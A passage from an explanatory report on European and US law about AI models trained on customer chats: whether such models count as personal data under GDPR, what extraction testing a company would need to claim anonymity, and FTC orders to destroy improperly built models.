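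The EDPB's opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. Another German regulator, in Baden-Württemberg, had already taken a view closer to the EDPB's in October 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

#### Guidance and rulings since 2025

The CNIL turned the EDPB's test into a procedure, finalized in July 2025 and set out in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Its warning signs include names and addresses in the training data, rare or duplicate records, a model that is large for its dataset, training without differential privacy, and fine-tuning on personal data. A bot fine-tuned on raw support chats would show nearly all of these signs, so its developer would have to run extraction attacks before calling it anonymous. The CNIL also accepts that strong protections around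 a non-anonymous model may take the *use* of the whole system outside the GDPR, but only after attack tests on that system.

In July 2026 the EDPB issued *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as a draft for consultation. The draft follows the EDPS v SRB ruling in accepting that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. A vendor that holds both the weights and the log could then be handling personal data while a client that can only chat with the bot is not. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out that the draft also treats information as anonymous if it doesn't "relate" to an individual. Hamburg's authority based its case on this point, so the final guidelines may reopen that argument.

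The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have decided whether a model is personal data. The nearest rulings concern copyright. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized, and the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it stored no pictures. The status of the trained model also came up in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court of Justice that the questions about training are inadmissible, since nothing suggests that Google trained on the publisher's articles. A copyright ruling would be only a partial guide anyway, because a model could hold a person's email address without copying any protected work.

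### The evidence a company would need

The EDPB gives no percentage for "insignificant", but the 15.9 percent of email addresses that Furukawa and Oprea recovered from their medical chats is clearly too high. Dates of birth in the same chats hardly leaked at all, but a company can't average the two results, because a model that reveals email addresses isn't anonymous even if it protects dates of birth.

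Sampling is a weak way to prove anonymity. If a company tries to recover the details of 3,000 random customers and fails every time, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 percent. With a million customers, that still allows up to 1,000 leaks. Since the legal test for anonymity protects every person, the company should try to recover the details of everyone in the training set. Fifty guesses each for a million customers is 50 million attempts, which is feasible with a small model and about as many as Hu and colleagues made in their experiment.

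The company also needs test results for customers whose chats it left out of training, to rule out lucky guesses. Some tests should use the model's weights directly, because the EDPB wants regulators to consider an attacker who has them.

The EDPB lists several types of attack, including membership inference, regurgitation of training text and reconstruction of records, and a model that resists one may not resist the others. It also expects the company to document what it removed before training, why it needed the rest, how the amount of data compares with the size of the model, and who tested the model and when. If these documents don't support the claim that the model is anonymous, a regulator can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data.

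A strong person-level guarantee of differential privacy would be better evidence that a model is anonymous than any number of failed attempts to extract personal data, but most support bots won't have one. A company that fine-tuned on raw transcripts should probably treat the model as personal data and budget for regular retraining. A company that trained on scrubbed and rewritten chats, with no names or codes left to memorize, has a more plausible claim to anonymity but should still keep testing the model. If someone later extracts a customer's details, the CNIL may treat it as a data breach and require the company to retrain or withdraw the model. The company may also have to report the breach within 72 hours.

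### Orders to delete a model

European regulators can do more than fine a company that trained a model unlawfully. The EDPB confirms that they may order the company to erase the affected data or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and a regulator may accept retraining instead.

In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies to destroy models built on data they obtained or used improperly, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. These are the best-known orders:

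| Year | Company | What it did, according to the FTC | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Collected Facebook users' data by deception | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| 2021 | Everalbum | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Face recognition models developed with users' photos |
| 2022 | WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | Collected children's data without parents' consent | The data and algorithms derived from it |
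| 2023 | Edmodo | Collected pupils' data without valid consent | Models built with that data |
| 2023 | Ring | Let staff watch customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| 2023 | Rite Aid | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images and algorithms developed with them |

A few other orders, mostly against sellers of location or browsing data, contain similar clauses. The total is small, given that thousands of companies trained models on customer data over those roughly seven years. Nearly all the orders came from settlements, so courts have hardly tested the remedy. The Alexa settlement was milder, since it stopped Amazon from using deleted recordings in future products.

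None of the orders in the table involved a language model trained on conversations. But the FTC warned in February 2024 that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms to allow AI training on data it already held. An American broadband company that had promised to use customers' chats only for support would be an obvious target if it did this.

The American remedy doesn't depend on whether anyone can extract data from the model. Everalbum had to delete its models because of how it got the photos. Under the EDPB's approach, if the sister company unlawfully trained its lending tool on support chats and then made the tool anonymous, the unlawful training would not make later use of the tool unlawful. A regulator could still penalize the training and might order the company to erase the tool, but it would have to show that erasure was proportionate.
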